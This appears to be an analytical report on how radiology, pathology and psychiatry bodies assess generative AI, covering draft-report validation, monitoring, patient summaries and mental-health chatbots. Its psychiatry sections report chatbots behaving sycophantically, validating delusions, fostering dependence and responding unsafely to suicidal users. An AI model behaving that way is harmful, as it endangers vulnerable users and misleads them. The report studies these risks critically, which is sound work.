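In its letter, ACR also argued that the FDA should not depend on studies that compare physicians' performance with and without AI, partly because the results vary with the physicians and partly because such studies discourage developers. It preferred tests of the software alone, with a clear description of the intended users, followed by validation and monitoring at each site. There is a reasonable case for this, but it leaves each hospital to find out how its radiologists perform with the software. Hospitals would then need a method for testing drafts, which makes the lack of one in the parameter matter more.

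### Whether anyone sells a report-drafting model

The parameter remarks that nobody markets foundation models of this kind for patient care in the United States, and this still appeared to be true in early December 2026. Companies cannot sell software that turns an image into a draft report until the FDA authorizes it (Palmer 2026, *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*). At least three companies have received the FDA's breakthrough designation for such software. Cognita was first, in March (Hall 2026, *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation*), followed by Aidoc in June and Harrison.ai in November.

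The software has nevertheless reached hospitals. Palmer reported that radiology practices were already using such tools in research studies approved by institutional review boards, including practices belonging to Radiology Partners, a large group that had bought Cognita in late 2025. ACR's advice to consider this kind of review was therefore appropriate, even if its remark about the market might lead a manager to think the question could wait.

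Some products on sale also come close to what ACR described. One is DeepHealth's chest X-ray detector, which is derived from a foundation model, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). HOPPR's Presto tool comes closer. It takes findings from AI models that a practice has chosen and puts them into a draft report in the radiologist's own template. Presto has been commercially available since June, according to Imaging Technology News' *HOPPR Launches Presto to Help Simplify Draft Reporting in Radiology Workflows* (2026).

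HOPPR also has a foundation model that describes chest CT scans in words, covering the lungs, heart, bones and upper abdomen. It offers this one to development teams, according to Imaging Technology News' *New AI Model for Chest CT Exams Now Available from HOPPR* (2026). Both products are consistent with ACR's remark, but only if "foundation model," "marketed" and "patient care" are read narrowly.

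### Taking one drafting tool through the steps

Aidoc's First Read is a useful test of ACR's steps. The tool would write preliminary chest X-ray reports covering more than 100 findings, according to Reuter (2026) in *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*. The FDA's designation is much narrower, applying to the tool's use in detecting and describing four life-threatening findings, according to Palmer. Hartford HealthCare, an Aidoc customer, planned to try First Read in its emergency departments and intensive care units in the summer of 2026.

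The early steps would go smoothly at a hospital like this. A radiologist takes the request to the governance group. Because the FDA has not authorized the tool, the group sends the plan to the institutional review board and the lawyers. Someone enters the tool's version and intended patients in the inventory.

The group would also have to decide who may act on a draft. Barry Stein, a radiologist and Hartford's chief clinical innovation officer, told Palmer that the tool would have its biggest immediate effect in emergency and intensive care, among clinicians already comfortable looking at X-rays. The risk changes if those clinicians act on a draft before a radiologist has corrected it. In its letter, ACR put drafts that a qualified physician reviews in a middle tier of risk, and output that influences care with little or no such review in the highest tier.

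Local acceptance testing is the worst fit. For the four designated findings, the practice can calculate sensitivity and specificity as it would for any detector. For a finding that appears on one X-ray in 1,000, it would need about 20,000 X-rays to collect 20 examples, and the range of uncertainty would still be as wide as in the collapsed-lung test. Even Cognita's chief executive, Louis Blankemeier, who has more data than most hospitals, told Palmer that testing every finding would be "infeasible."

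The chance of a false finding also grows with the number of findings a model considers. Suppose a model considers 100 possible findings on each normal X-ray and correctly leaves out each one 99% of the time. If its errors are independent, about 63% of the drafts (1 − 0.99^100) will contain at least one false finding. At 99.9%, the share falls to about 10%. Real errors probably cluster on difficult images, which would lower both figures, but a specificity that looks excellent for a single-task detector could still make a drafting tool useless. Sham Sokka of DeepHealth made a similar point to Palmer, saying that report generation demands high specificity as well as high sensitivity.

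Counting findings also misses errors in how a draft describes them, such as the wrong size or position. Eun Kyoung Hong, a radiologist at Stanford who has evaluated more than ten drafting models, told Palmer that they are generally weak at measuring findings and locating them precisely. They can still hallucinate, some more than others. A practice could have two radiologists grade a sample of drafts, scoring each error by whether it would change the patient's treatment. ACR's rules allow this because they let a practice choose its own measures, but they don't cover how a small practice should begin.

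Monitoring is harder than it looks, even though every draft leaves a record of what the radiologist changed. ACR wants practices to log whether users accept, reject or overrule AI output, but a radiologist rarely does any of these to a whole draft. One edit may replace "tiny" with "small" and another may delete a fracture that isn't there, and a simple count of edits would not distinguish them.

A deeper problem with using the final report as the check is that a radiologist who starts from the machine's draft no longer provides independent evidence of whether the machine was right. With an ordinary detector, the radiologist can read the image without starting from the machine's text, so the report is at least partly independent. If a draft omits a rib fracture and the radiologist overlooks it too, the draft and report agree, and the monitoring system records a success. Drafts will therefore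 appear more accurate the more a radiologist trusts them. ACR's proposal to track edits has the same weakness, although it would catch a sudden change after an update.

Time savings make this harder to judge. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* reports that a draft cut reporting time by 49% in the company's pilot study. Some of that must come from dictating less, and some could come from looking less carefully. A practice could find out more by giving radiologists a random sample of X-rays without the draft and comparing the two readings afterwards. This would use some of the time the tool is supposed to save, but it seems the most direct way to see what the radiologists are missing.

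First Read may also be harder to switch off than a single-purpose detector. A hospital can take a faulty fracture detector offline and keep its other detectors running. If First Read became unreliable on fractures alone, the hospital might have to give up the whole draft or keep using it despite the known weakness, unless Aidoc let it suppress individual findings. The American College of Radiology's Council version does include planning for outages, with training in how to go back to working without AI. That training will matter more once radiologists are used to editing drafts and seldom dictate a full report.

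ACR may have to work out some of these details soon. On 1 December 2026 it launched an accreditation program for facilities that use imaging AI, according to Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026). The program builds on the parameter, starts with ten pilot sites in early 2027, and covers certain AI tools that the FDA does not regulate as devices. Assessors' checks will include local acceptance testing and continuous monitoring. If a pilot site uses software that generates text, assessors will need to decide what counts as an adequate test of that text.

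## Choosing risks and safeguards in pathology

Pathologists diagnose disease from tissue, blood and other samples. Their laboratories already have to show that a test works before they report its results, so a pathologist who wants to try an AI tool can start from an established method. The method works well for programs that look for cancer on a slide, but much less well for programs that write text. The College of American Pathologists (CAP) has adopted very little guidance on such text-writing programs.

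### What CAP has officially adopted

The College of American Pathologists (CAP) appears to have no approved position statement on generative AI. Its official comments on the technology have mainly been to Congress. In its *Statement for the Record* (2026), submitted to a House subcommittee on 3 February, CAP wrote one sentence about generative AI, noting that the models can produce output "not grounded in truth." The statement represents CAP as a whole, although it includes no record of a vote by a governing body.

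CAP named four risks. The first was that makers design pathology tools to flag anything that might matter, which can lead to overdiagnosis and inappropriate treatment if a pathologist simply accepts the flags. The second was false output. The third was bias from training data that is unbalanced or doesn't match the place where a laboratory uses the model. The fourth was overfitting, when a model does very well on its training data and badly on new cases. This order suits the AI that CAP described as already in use, which screens blood and Pap smears and analyzes prostate biopsies. A language model can fail in the opposite way, by omitting or changing a finding in a fluent sentence that gives the reader no reason to check it.

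CAP had sent another subcommittee nearly the same text five months earlier. That version, the College of American Pathologists' *Statement for the Record* (2025), also argued that FDA review helps laboratories by showing them what data a company used to train and test a device, and it asked for suitable payment for AI. The February version kept the sentence on generative AI unchanged but omitted both points, perhaps because the second subcommittee deals with employment.

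The safeguards in both statements apply to all kinds of AI. CAP wants a physician to review and approve the output, and wants the pathologists who oversee a laboratory to lead in choosing, setting up and monitoring its AI. It also wants them to evaluate each system on their own laboratory's data, much as radiologists do in local acceptance testing.

CAP accredits laboratories, which gives it a stronger tool than statements to Congress. The federal government lets it inspect them under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA), the law that governs laboratory testing, and inspectors work from CAP's checklists. According to the College of American Pathologists' *CAP Puts Patient Safety and Regulatory Clarity at the Forefront* (2025), the key updates in the latest edition concerned samples that patients collect themselves and digital pathology, which means scanning glass slides so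 that pathologists can read them on a screen. Karen Roush of the checklists committee told Newitt (2026) that CAP revised the digital pathology section partly to keep up with AI.

The same edition has a disclaimer about AI, meant to protect CAP's copyright. Earle Collum, who chairs CAP's accreditation council, explained in the podcast *Essential checklist updates for laboratory accreditation* (2025) that laboratories may not use AI to manipulate the checklists. A new requirement on risk management, GEN.20315, probably matters more for language models. *2025 checklist* (Newitt, 2026) says that laboratories must identify, control and monitor risks, and that CAP intends them to start when they bring in a new method, instrument or workflow. A program that summarizes reports would seem to count as a new workflow, but the laboratory would have to work out the risks for itself.

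### What CAP's members have published

CAP's members have written far more than CAP has adopted. Hanna, Olson and colleagues (2024) call *Recommendations for Performance Evaluation of Machine Learning in Pathology* a concept paper from CAP. They proposed ways to evaluate machine learning in patient testing, from assessing the risks before a tool goes live to training staff and controlling later changes. They wrote that laboratories had no formal guidelines for this work, so they were not presenting the paper as a formal guideline.

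Experts from CAP, the Digital Pathology Association and the Association for Pathology Informatics collaborated on a five-article series devoted to generative AI in the *Archives of Pathology & Laboratory Medicine*. They wanted to show practicing pathologists the benefits and limits of the tools, according to the Association for Pathology Informatics' *API CAP DPA joint publication series on AI*. CAP's press release for the last article, *Generative AI* (2025), attributes the series to "members" of the three organizations, which suggests that the series doesn't commit any of them to a policy.

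One article introduces generative AI. In *Ethical and Regulatory Perspectives on Generative Artificial Intelligence in Pathology*, Jackson, Rashidi and colleagues (2025) call for vendors, health care organizations, regulators, professionals and professional societies to share accountability, which gives CAP, as a professional society, its own responsibilities. Cecchini, Borowitz and colleagues, in *Harnessing the Power of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Pathology Education*, want people to keep overseeing AI in teaching. McCaffrey, Jackups and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Pathology Practice*, cover laboratory tests in fields such as chemistry and microbiology. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Anatomic Pathology* (2025) covers diagnosis from tissue.

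CAP's September 2025 webinar was mostly about benefits. It opened with a disclaimer that the panelists spoke only for themselves. Hattab and colleagues showed how a language model might gather a patient's history from the medical record, fill in a cancer report from spoken instructions, or flag a report that confuses the right breast with the left. Their slides describe copying and pasting text into a model as a fast and cheap way to experiment. The only drawback they list is that it doesn't streamline the work. A laboratory that did this with real reports would also need to know where the text was sent.

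The table lists the risks in the order each source gives them. For the article on anatomic pathology, the order comes from CAP's press release.

| Source | Status | Risks, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Jackson and colleagues | Members' article | Risks to patients, communities, professionals and the scientific process |
| McCaffrey and colleagues | Members' article | Bias, hallucination, fitting AI into existing work, acceptance by users |
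| *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Anatomic Pathology* | Members' article | Bias, data privacy, need for thorough validation |
| Hattab and colleagues | Panelists' opinions | Hardly any |
| College of American Pathologists, February 2026 | Official statement | Over-cautious flags, hallucination, bias, overfitting |

None of these sources presents its order as a ranking, so listing bias before hallucination doesn't show that they considered it more important. Hanna and colleagues aren't in the table because they start from a procedure. According to CAP Today's *Pathology informatics selected abstracts* (2024), they tell each laboratory to carry out its own risk assessment, look for sources of variability and error, and check for bias and whether the model suits the laboratory's data.

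### Verification and validation

Laboratories check a test by verifying or validating it. Verification confirms that the test performs in the laboratory as its maker says it does. Validation, which takes more work, establishes how well a test performs when the maker's figures don't cover the way the laboratory will use it. Hanna and colleagues apply the same distinction to AI. A laboratory verifies a model that regulators have authorized and that it hasn't modified, and validates one that it has modified or built.

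Albert (2025), in *Working out AI validation and implementation*, told readers of CAP's magazine that they need to fully validate even a tool with FDA authorization. Nicholas Spies, a member of CAP's AI Committee, told her that the usual checks for a laboratory test may not be enough to show how an AI tool handles unusual cases, whether it is biased, or what happens when the patient population changes.

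*Advancing laboratory medicine through consistent data and responsible oversight*, from the Association for Diagnostics & Laboratory Medicine (ADLM), a society for laboratory professionals, sets out what CLIA requires laboratories to check. For a blood glucose test, accuracy is how close the result comes to the true value, and precision is how closely repeated measurements agree. The reportable range is the span of values the instrument can measure reliably. The reference interval is the range laboratories expect in healthy people.

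The first two apply easily to a program that looks for cancer. The University of Texas Medical Branch in Galveston tested a prostate tool on 318 of its own slides, 104 with cancer and 214 without. Harshwardhan Thaker, who leads the department, checked the original diagnosis on every slide himself. The tool rated 91% of the cancers as high probability and the rest as medium, and it rated two benign slides as high. Thaker told Albert that the sensitivity was 100% and the specificity 99%.

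These figures are good, but they use different cutoffs. The 100% sensitivity counts both high and medium ratings as positive, while the 99% specificity counts only high ones. Counting only high ratings lowers the sensitivity to 91%. Albert doesn't report how many benign slides were rated medium, so the specificity with medium ratings included is unknown. The 100% is also uncertain because the sample had only 104 cancers, and the 95% confidence interval goes down to about 96.5%. Still, the department learned how the tool performed on its own slides, and its pathologists continue to read every slide themselves.

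Laboratories also keep checking a test after they adopt it, often by running a sample with a known result. At the University of Pittsburgh, Matthew Hanna and his colleagues run daily controls on a tool that measures tissue stains. They have started monthly checks to see whether this and other models have drifted from their original output. Hanna, who chairs CAP's AI Committee and is the concept paper's first author, told Albert that pathologists agree on the need for monitoring but haven't settled how often to do it.

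In 2026 the Digital Pathology Association added more detail for tools that read images. Its *Recommendation Statement for the Validation, Implementation, and Clinical Application of Artificial Intelligence*, by Silberman, Parwani and colleagues, recommends that laboratories validate the slide scanner separately from the AI. It also calls for evidence that the AI works with each model of scanner, because changing the scanner can change the image a program receives from the same slide. Four of the 11 authors had also worked on CAP's concept paper, so the two documents aren't independent.

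Silberman and colleagues generally recommend comparing a tool's output with the judgment of at least three pathologists. They allow exceptions. For example, when a language model helps write reports in one pathologist's style, that pathologist can be the only judge. This makes sense for judging style, and even for judging whether a draft says what the pathologist meant, but one pathologist's judgment doesn't help much in evaluating text meant for other readers.

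### Testing a model that summarizes reports for patients

McCaffrey and colleagues include result summaries among the uses of generative AI. Suppose a laboratory wants a general-purpose language model to turn breast biopsy reports into plain English for patients. The maker has published no performance figures for this use, so the laboratory has nothing to verify and must validate the model itself. It might not realize this, because although Hanna and colleagues cover AI at every stage of patient testing, including the stage after the measurement, a manager could reasonably think of a summary as a letter to the patient rather than part of a test.

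The review *Artificial intelligence and triple negative breast cancer* includes invented results among the risks of generative AI in pathology. In a hypothetical case, a breast cancer report gives a borderline result for HER2, a protein that some cancer drugs target, and a follow-up test is pending. The model states in a well-written sentence that the cancer is HER2-negative, and the patient concludes that those drugs are no use to her.

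To measure accuracy, the laboratory can compare each summary with the original report, which is easier than checking a draft against an image. It could list the facts that matter to a patient, such as the side, the diagnosis, the grade, the two receptor results and any pending tests. Two pathologists would mark each fact as right, wrong or missing. Say they check six facts in each of 200 summaries and find 12 errors, all in different summaries. The model got 99% of the facts right, but 6% of the patients would have received a summary with a mistake. A vendor would probably advertise the 99%. The pathologists would also have to read each summary for claims that are not in the report, because no list made in advance can include them.

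Precision is harder to test, because a language model may word the same summary differently each time. Changes in wording are harmless unless the facts change too. If the model gets the HER2 result wrong in one run out of five, a single test run has a 20% chance of revealing the error. Five runs raise the chance to about 67%, but there is five times as much to read.

The other two measures hardly carry over to language models. A glucose analyzer can flag a sample that is outside its range, but a language model may summarize a report on a very rare tumor, or one that contradicts itself, as readily as a routine report. The laboratory would have to set the limits, perhaps by allowing only breast biopsy reports in a standard format. The reference interval has no equivalent because a summary has no normal range.

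Even a careful laboratory would struggle to compare its results with those of other laboratories. The breast cancer review notes that free text lacks standardized benchmarks and metrics, so two hospitals could draw up different lists of facts and both report 99%. CAP is well placed to help because it runs proficiency testing, in which many laboratories analyze the same sample and compare their results. It could send laboratories the same invented reports to summarize, with an agreed list of facts and a common way to grade errors.

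Monitoring would need some adjustment too. The laboratory could run the same 20 reports through the model every month, as Pittsburgh does with its standard images, but a change in the output wouldn't by itself mean something had gone wrong, so someone would have to read the new summaries and decide.

None of these checks shows whether patients understand what they read. "No cancer in this sample" is accurate, but a worried patient might take it as a promise that there is no cancer anywhere. Laboratory validation compares a result with a reference standard and normally doesn't involve patients. The simplest remedy is to ask some patients to explain the summary in their own words before the laboratory starts sending it out. CAP's call for physician review would help with the HER2 mistake, as long as the pathologist compares the summary with the report and doesn't just check that it makes sense.

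### Why official guidance is thin

Pathologists' organizations in other countries haven't done much more on generative AI. The British body, the Royal College of Pathologists (2023), issued a position statement on AI three months after ChatGPT appeared. The statement covered only cellular pathology (diagnosis from tissue and cells), didn't mention generative AI, and promised more detailed guidelines. In March 2026 the College was asking members for views to inform a new version (Royal College of Pathologists, 2026). An expert group with a mandate from the European Society of Pathology published *Digital transformation of pathology* (Eloy, Fraggetta and colleagues, 2025), which is mainly about moving from glass slides to digital ones.

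The Royal College of Pathologists of Australasia issued guidelines on AI in January 2025 that include a checklist for assessing tools, as Fletcher (2025) reported in *Pathologists' guide to artificial intelligence*. Radiologists in the region already had a document specifically on generative AI, RANZCR's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2024).

Lack of evidence is one reason for the delay. Hanna told Albert that when he and his co-authors wrote the concept paper, too few studies had tested machine learning in clinical use to support formal guidelines. By December 2025 he thought the field was close to having enough, although the studies might use such different technology that they would be hard to combine. The AI Committee was then writing a guide to putting AI into practice, which it planned to submit to a journal in 2026. It was also considering formal guidelines.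 The shortage of studies explains why CAP has no evidence-based guideline, but not why it has no position statement. The Society of General Internal Medicine relied partly on expert consensus for its 2024 statement, and CAP wouldn't need a clinical trial to say that a pathologist should check a summary before a patient sees it.

Many laboratory professionals also expect AI to be regulated mostly under existing rules. CAP asked Congress not to duplicate current regulations. ADLM wants Congress to update CLIA to cover AI, and in *Artificial intelligence in laboratory medicine* (2026) it urged policymakers to build on methods that laboratories already use. That approach is sensible for AI that predicts or classifies, which ADLM's position statement covers, but the statement explicitly excludes generative AI.

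CAP also told Congress that AI adoption was slow partly because only about a quarter of pathology practices use digital slides, which most AI that reads tissue needs. The low use of digital slides may also have reduced the demand for guidance. Language models don't need digital slides, so a laboratory without a slide scanner can still paste its reports into a chatbot. Hattab and colleagues told pathologists that generative AI was more accessible than digital pathology.

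## Choosing risks and safeguards in psychiatry

The chatbots that worry psychiatrists most are the ones patients use at home, often without telling anyone. A radiology department or laboratory can refuse to buy an AI tool, test it first or switch it off, but psychiatrists have no such control over these chatbots. Most of the safeguards in the radiologists' and pathologists' guidance can't be applied, because no clinician chose the program, checked its output or recorded its version.

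Using language models for psychological support is common. *The Impact of GenAI on Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (Wright, 2025) cited a survey in which 48.7% of participants had done so in the past year. *Medical groups make recommendations for FDA regulation of genAI mental health devices* (Craven, 2025) reported that the figure applies to people with at least one mental health condition, so it is weak evidence about the general public. Most users wanted personal advice or help with anxiety or depression. Many of the products, such as ChatGPT and Character.AI, are general chatbots that their makers offer for everyday tasks, entertainment or companionship.

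### From advising members to advising the FDA

The American Psychiatric Association's 2023 staff advisory was mostly about psychiatrists' own use of AI. *APA Urges Caution About Incorporating AI Into Clinical Practice* reported that the staff strongly recommended that members avoid entering any patient data into systems like ChatGPT, because the terms of many such tools let the company use whatever a person types. The staff also asked psychiatrists to be open with patients about AI, particularly when it acts in a "human" capacity. They discussed therapy chatbots mainly as something a psychiatrist might recommend, warning that these lacked an evidence base and suggesting the association's App Evaluation Model for checking them. They said little about patients who had already found a chatbot on their own.

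The association's position statement, *Role of Augmented Intelligence in Clinical Practice and Research*, dates from March 2024.

In October 2025, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee was about to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. The American Psychiatric Association's *Comments on Docket No. FDA–2025–N–2338* (2025), a letter dated 17 October, asked the agency to have developers train and evaluate models with established psychiatric questionnaires, not only general language benchmarks. It gave the example of the PHQ-9, which scores nine symptoms of depression. It also asked for evidence that a device works fairly for different groups of patients, a label describing its training data and limits, and notice of every update. The questionnaires would help to show whether users improve on average. They would be much less useful for finding rare, dangerous replies, because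 a single dangerous reply would barely change the average.

Brooke Trainum, the association's senior director of practice policy, spoke to the committee on 6 November. According to the FDA transcript, she said the greatest concern was AI that deals directly with patients looking for therapy. She asked for safeguards on even the lowest-risk tools, such as administrative software, and for restrictions on high-risk models that are causing harm. She wanted to keep the public from using models whose risk is too high. These requests went well beyond the caution of 2023. Later that month, the American Psychiatric Association (2025) told the FDA in a second letter that oversight of AI devices was fragmented and often inconsistent.

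Turning to regulators made sense, since advice to psychiatrists can't protect a patient who never mentions the chatbot. But the committee's meeting was an awkward place to raise the problem, because the chatbots that most patients use were largely outside its scope. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) reports that the chair, Ami Bhatt, opened the meeting by explaining that it would concentrate on devices intended to diagnose or treat mental health conditions, not on widely available AI tools.

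### The psychologists' advisory and survey

The American Psychological Association, though not a medical society, has published the most detailed guidance on chatbots that people use on their own. In December 2024 it wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, which acts against deceptive business practices, about chatbots that lacked FDA clearance and any required evidence of safety (Harris, 2025). It issued a health advisory in November 2025 with help from a 15-member expert panel.

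The American Psychological Association limited the advisory to products that consumers use, with or without a clinician's supervision. It left out note-writing software, decision support for clinicians and FDA-authorized treatments, the subjects most medical societies concentrate on. Its main advice is that chatbots and wellness apps should not replace a qualified professional, though they may be a suitable addition to ongoing therapy. For example, a patient with social anxiety might rehearse introductions with a chatbot and then practice with people.

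The advisory also asks clinicians to raise the subject with patients instead of waiting for patients to mention it. Although this doesn't help people who have no clinician, it is probably the most useful safeguard in the document, because clinicians can adopt it immediately without the cooperation of any company or lawmaker.

In April 2026 the American Psychological Association surveyed licensed psychologists. *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* reports the results, which mix observations of patients with opinions about the technology.

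| What psychologists reported | Share | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Patients felt supported or validated by a chatbot | 68% | Observation |
| Patients used chatbots to reinforce healthy coping skills | 41% | Observation |
| Patients had used AI to diagnose themselves | 39% | Observation |
| Patients were becoming dependent on a chatbot | 36% | Observation |
| Patients were developing distorted thinking or delusions | 15% | Observation |
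| Chatbots may reinforce negative behavior or delusional beliefs | 97% | Opinion |
| Chatbots may inadvertently encourage self-harm | 89% | Opinion |
| Chatbots will be able to help when no professional is available | 40% | Opinion |

None of these figures measures harm to patients. The 36% is a share of psychologists, and a psychologist with one dependent patient counts as much as a psychologist with ten. If 100 psychologists saw 40 patients each, and 36 of those psychologists had noticed dependence in a single patient, that would be 36 patients out of 4,000, or 0.9%. The survey can't show whether the true share is higher or lower. The first two figures in the table also cover only psychologists whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, and the press release doesn't make clear whether the same is true of the figures for dependence and delusions.

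The association invited more than 22,000 psychologists to take the survey and received 1,242 responses, a completion rate it gives as 6.3%. Psychologists with a striking case to report may have been more likely to answer. The survey is still useful as a guide to what clinicians should ask about, and the benefits it reports deserve as much attention as the harms, since both come from the same respondents.

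### Dependence

Trainum told the FDA's committee that some patients form parasocial relationships with chatbots, one-sided attachments like a fan's to a celebrity. She said these could increase loneliness and lead to pathological behavior. Her slides, *Patient-Provider Considerations in the Use of Gen AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health* (Trainum, 2025), list the risk without citing a study.

The American Psychological Association cites more sources, but they support its claims unevenly. One of its two sources for the claim that chatbots foster unhealthy dependence is a qualitative study of people attached to Replika, a companion chatbot. It can show that dependence happens and what it is like, but not how common it is. The other source, judging by its title, is about chatbots *reducing* loneliness and suicidal thoughts in students. The association also cites a survey in which 33% of teenagers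 said they would rather discuss something serious with an AI companion than with a person. Other figures in Wright's slides suggest that most teenagers who use AI companions don't start for that reason. Asked why they use them, 30% of teenagers chose entertainment, 28% curiosity and 6% wanting to feel less lonely.

To prevent dependence, the association wants developers to make chatbots seem less human, prompt users to take breaks, and limit the software's memory so that it doesn't create the illusion of a continuing relationship. Limiting memory has a serious drawback, because a chatbot that doesn't retain last week's conversation has no record of an overdose the user mentioned in it. The same advisory lists understanding a user's history as one of the essential abilities that chatbots have not been shown to have.

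Reminders may not achieve much either. When Bhatt asked about alerts for patients, Trainum said people often ignore frequent ones. Tom Maddox, a cardiologist on the committee, argued that reminders alone weren't enough and that regulators might have to limit what these systems are allowed to do. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth, whose team built the therapy chatbot Therabot, said its design continuously signals that it is a tool and not a person. He still expected users to bond with a therapeutic tool, and thought its design should direct that bond toward treatment rather than companionship.

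### Delusions

Many chatbots tend to agree with their users, which AI researchers call sycophancy. If a patient believes that his neighbors are spying on him, a therapist would explore the belief without endorsing it, but a chatbot may accept the belief and help him work out how they are spying.

Trainum said that chatbots may act as triggers for people who already have psychosis or a delusional disorder, and that more research is needed for everyone else. Her slides are less cautious. One, titled "AI induced psychosis", quotes an article from the association's newspaper, *Psychiatric News*, that describes a syndrome of delusions, hallucinations, disordered thinking and mood changes. The description could help a psychiatrist recognize a case, but it can't show that the chatbot caused the illness, because someone who is becoming psychotic may also start spending whole nights talking to a chatbot.

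The American Psychological Association draws on two papers about how a chatbot and a user could reinforce each other's false beliefs, and on a preliminary report that agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme. Its most direct evidence is a study by Moore and colleagues, who found that language models gave inappropriate responses in mental health situations. Two of the co-authors, Agnew and Ong, told the FDA's committee that prompts about delusions and suicide drew particularly unsafe responses. The study is good evidence of a hazard in the models tested, but it does not establish how often that hazard makes people ill, and newer models may behave differently.

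The association recommends that clinicians look for harmful patterns of chatbot use in patients with a history of delusions, psychosis or self-harm. It recommends the same for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder, because a chatbot can provide reassurance at any hour and so reinforce the compulsion to seek it. It also says developers should limit sycophancy and prevent their systems from validating delusions. Preventing validation is difficult because a chatbot often can't determine whether a belief is false. For example, a woman who writes that her husband is hiding money may be delusional or correct.

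### Suicidal crises

Both associations fear that a chatbot will miss a suicidal crisis or make it worse. Trainum cited news reports of real cases with severe consequences and asked for safety protocols that direct people to a professional before harm occurs. These reports are enough to justify a safeguard, but nobody can calculate a rate of harm from them, since conversations that end well rarely make the news.

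ICT&health's *Psychiatrists* describes a RAND study that tested three chatbots on 30 questions about suicide with varying levels of risk. ChatGPT and Claude generally responded appropriately to the low-risk and high-risk questions, while Gemini was less consistent. These results are fairly reassuring about single questions, but less so about a conversation that goes on for weeks, in which a user may never ask about suicide directly.

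The American Psychological Association wants every app to have a tested procedure for crises that immediately gives users contact details for human help, such as the US 988 crisis line. The FDA's committee wanted trials of AI therapy to report false negatives, which are signs of danger that the software treats as safe. Developers can reduce these by making the software more sensitive, but it will then raise more false alarms, which a person has to check.

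Omer Liran, a member of the committee, asked what would stop a company with a million users from hiring one mental health professional and declaring that a human was "in the loop." If the software wrongly flagged 1% of those users each day, someone would have to review 10,000 conversations. Chase Chick, who runs a company that uses licensed counselors as the human in the loop, answered that regulators should require enough counselors for the number of customers, but he did not suggest a ratio.

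### Confidentiality

The evidence on privacy is strong and mainly legal. HIPAA, the main US law on the privacy of health information, covers clinicians and health insurers, but generally not a company whose chatbot a patient uses at home. A psychiatrist who follows the 2023 advice keeps a patient's history out of ChatGPT, but the patient can still enter it. Trainum's slides describe people "confiding in non-confidential chatbots." The American Psychological Association adds that people may feel more private with an AI than with a person, which could lead them to reveal more. Neither association estimates how many people have been harmed by leaks or sales of such data.

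The American Psychiatric Association asked the FDA for standards on whether a device processes data locally or in the cloud, and for a ban on using the data for marketing or retraining without explicit consent. These rules would protect users of regulated devices but not of general chatbots. The psychologists want Congress to cover general chatbots too, with a privacy law that makes the most protective settings the default and bans the sale of personal data from conversations with AI.

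Strict privacy can conflict with the safeguards against suicide. The psychologists' advisory also calls for people to audit a sample of real conversations, so strangers would read some of them. At the FDA meeting, researchers from MIT proposed testing chatbots on simulated patients to avoid this problem. Jessica Jackson of the committee pointed out that such tests don't allow anyone to step in when a real user is in danger. An app could respect users' privacy and still protect them if it told them plainly who might read their messages and when, although some people would then say less.

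### Wellness products

A company that claims its app treats depression generally needs the FDA's permission to sell it, while a company that offers help with stress may not need it. Both associations object that people use stress products as if they were depression treatments. The usage survey supports their objection, since nearly 60% of those who turned to language models for support did so for depression. Data & Society's *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* also reports that language models regularly function as mental health tools. This risk has the best evidence of the five, although the evidence shows a gap in the rules and doesn't measure the resulting harm.

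Hull, a clinical psychologist at Slingshot AI, told the committee that the company tells users of its app, Ash, before and during use that the app cannot diagnose and does not replace other care. He argued that wellness products with such safeguards can remain low-risk under existing rules. Diana Zuckerman, who leads a health research center, replied in effect that the categories overlap, because a user with a mild problem can quickly reach a crisis. She also doubted that people who avoid therapy would heed a warning. Chatbots built for health purposes can also be unsafe. According to Harris, the National Eating Disorders Association withdrew its own chatbot, Tessa, in 2023 after it gave users weight-loss tips.

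The American Psychological Association wants standards for each kind of mental health tool, whatever its maker says it is for, and a law against chatbots posing as licensed professionals. Wright also asked for a public list of the products the FDA has cleared and those it has chosen not to regulate because it considers them low-risk. The American Psychiatric Association wants standard labels on all AI tools. In its *Survey of APA Members Reveals Optimism, Concern About Use of AI* (2026), 77% of psychiatrists supported requiring FDA clearance for therapy apps. In April 2026, the AMA asked Congress to require FDA review of chatbots that diagnose or treat mental health conditions, Healthcare Dive reported.

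Wright's list would be fairly easy to produce and would help clinicians answer patients' questions. Regulating general chatbots by how people use them is much harder, because the same program may suggest a recipe and then discuss a divorce. The FDA would have to review the whole program or make the company block conversations that resemble therapy. Blocking them might leave a distressed person with only a refusal.

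### Colleges outside the United States

Ireland's psychiatrists have taken the strictest position. In March 2026 their college joined two bodies for psychologists, counselors and psychotherapists in calling for a legal ban on AI therapy. Together the three bodies represent 14,300 professionals. The College of Psychiatrists of Ireland, IACP and PSI's *Legislation Required to Prohibit Artificial Intelligence (AI) Therapy* (2026) argues that AI may validate suicidal thoughts or delusions, cannot alert anyone to danger, and lacks the human relationship that therapy depends on. The three bodies accept AI for administration, information, approved therapeutic tools and training with simulated clients.

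All three of their references concern the relationship between patients and therapists. These support the claim that the relationship matters, but none tests whether a chatbot helps or harms. A ban might also fail to cover its main target. It would clearly apply to a product sold as an AI therapist, but it might not apply to ChatGPT, which people use as one, depending on how lawmakers define therapy.

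Like the American Psychiatric Association in 2023, the Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Psychiatrists has concentrated on its members' own use of AI. Its *Artificial intelligence and psychiatry* teaches through fictional cases. In one, a psychiatrist on call copies a chatbot's suggested reply to a suicidal patient without reviewing it. The reply doesn't involve emergency services, and the patient gets worse. The lesson about reviewing AI output is sound, but the college offers little guidance on what to do when patients consult a chatbot themselves.

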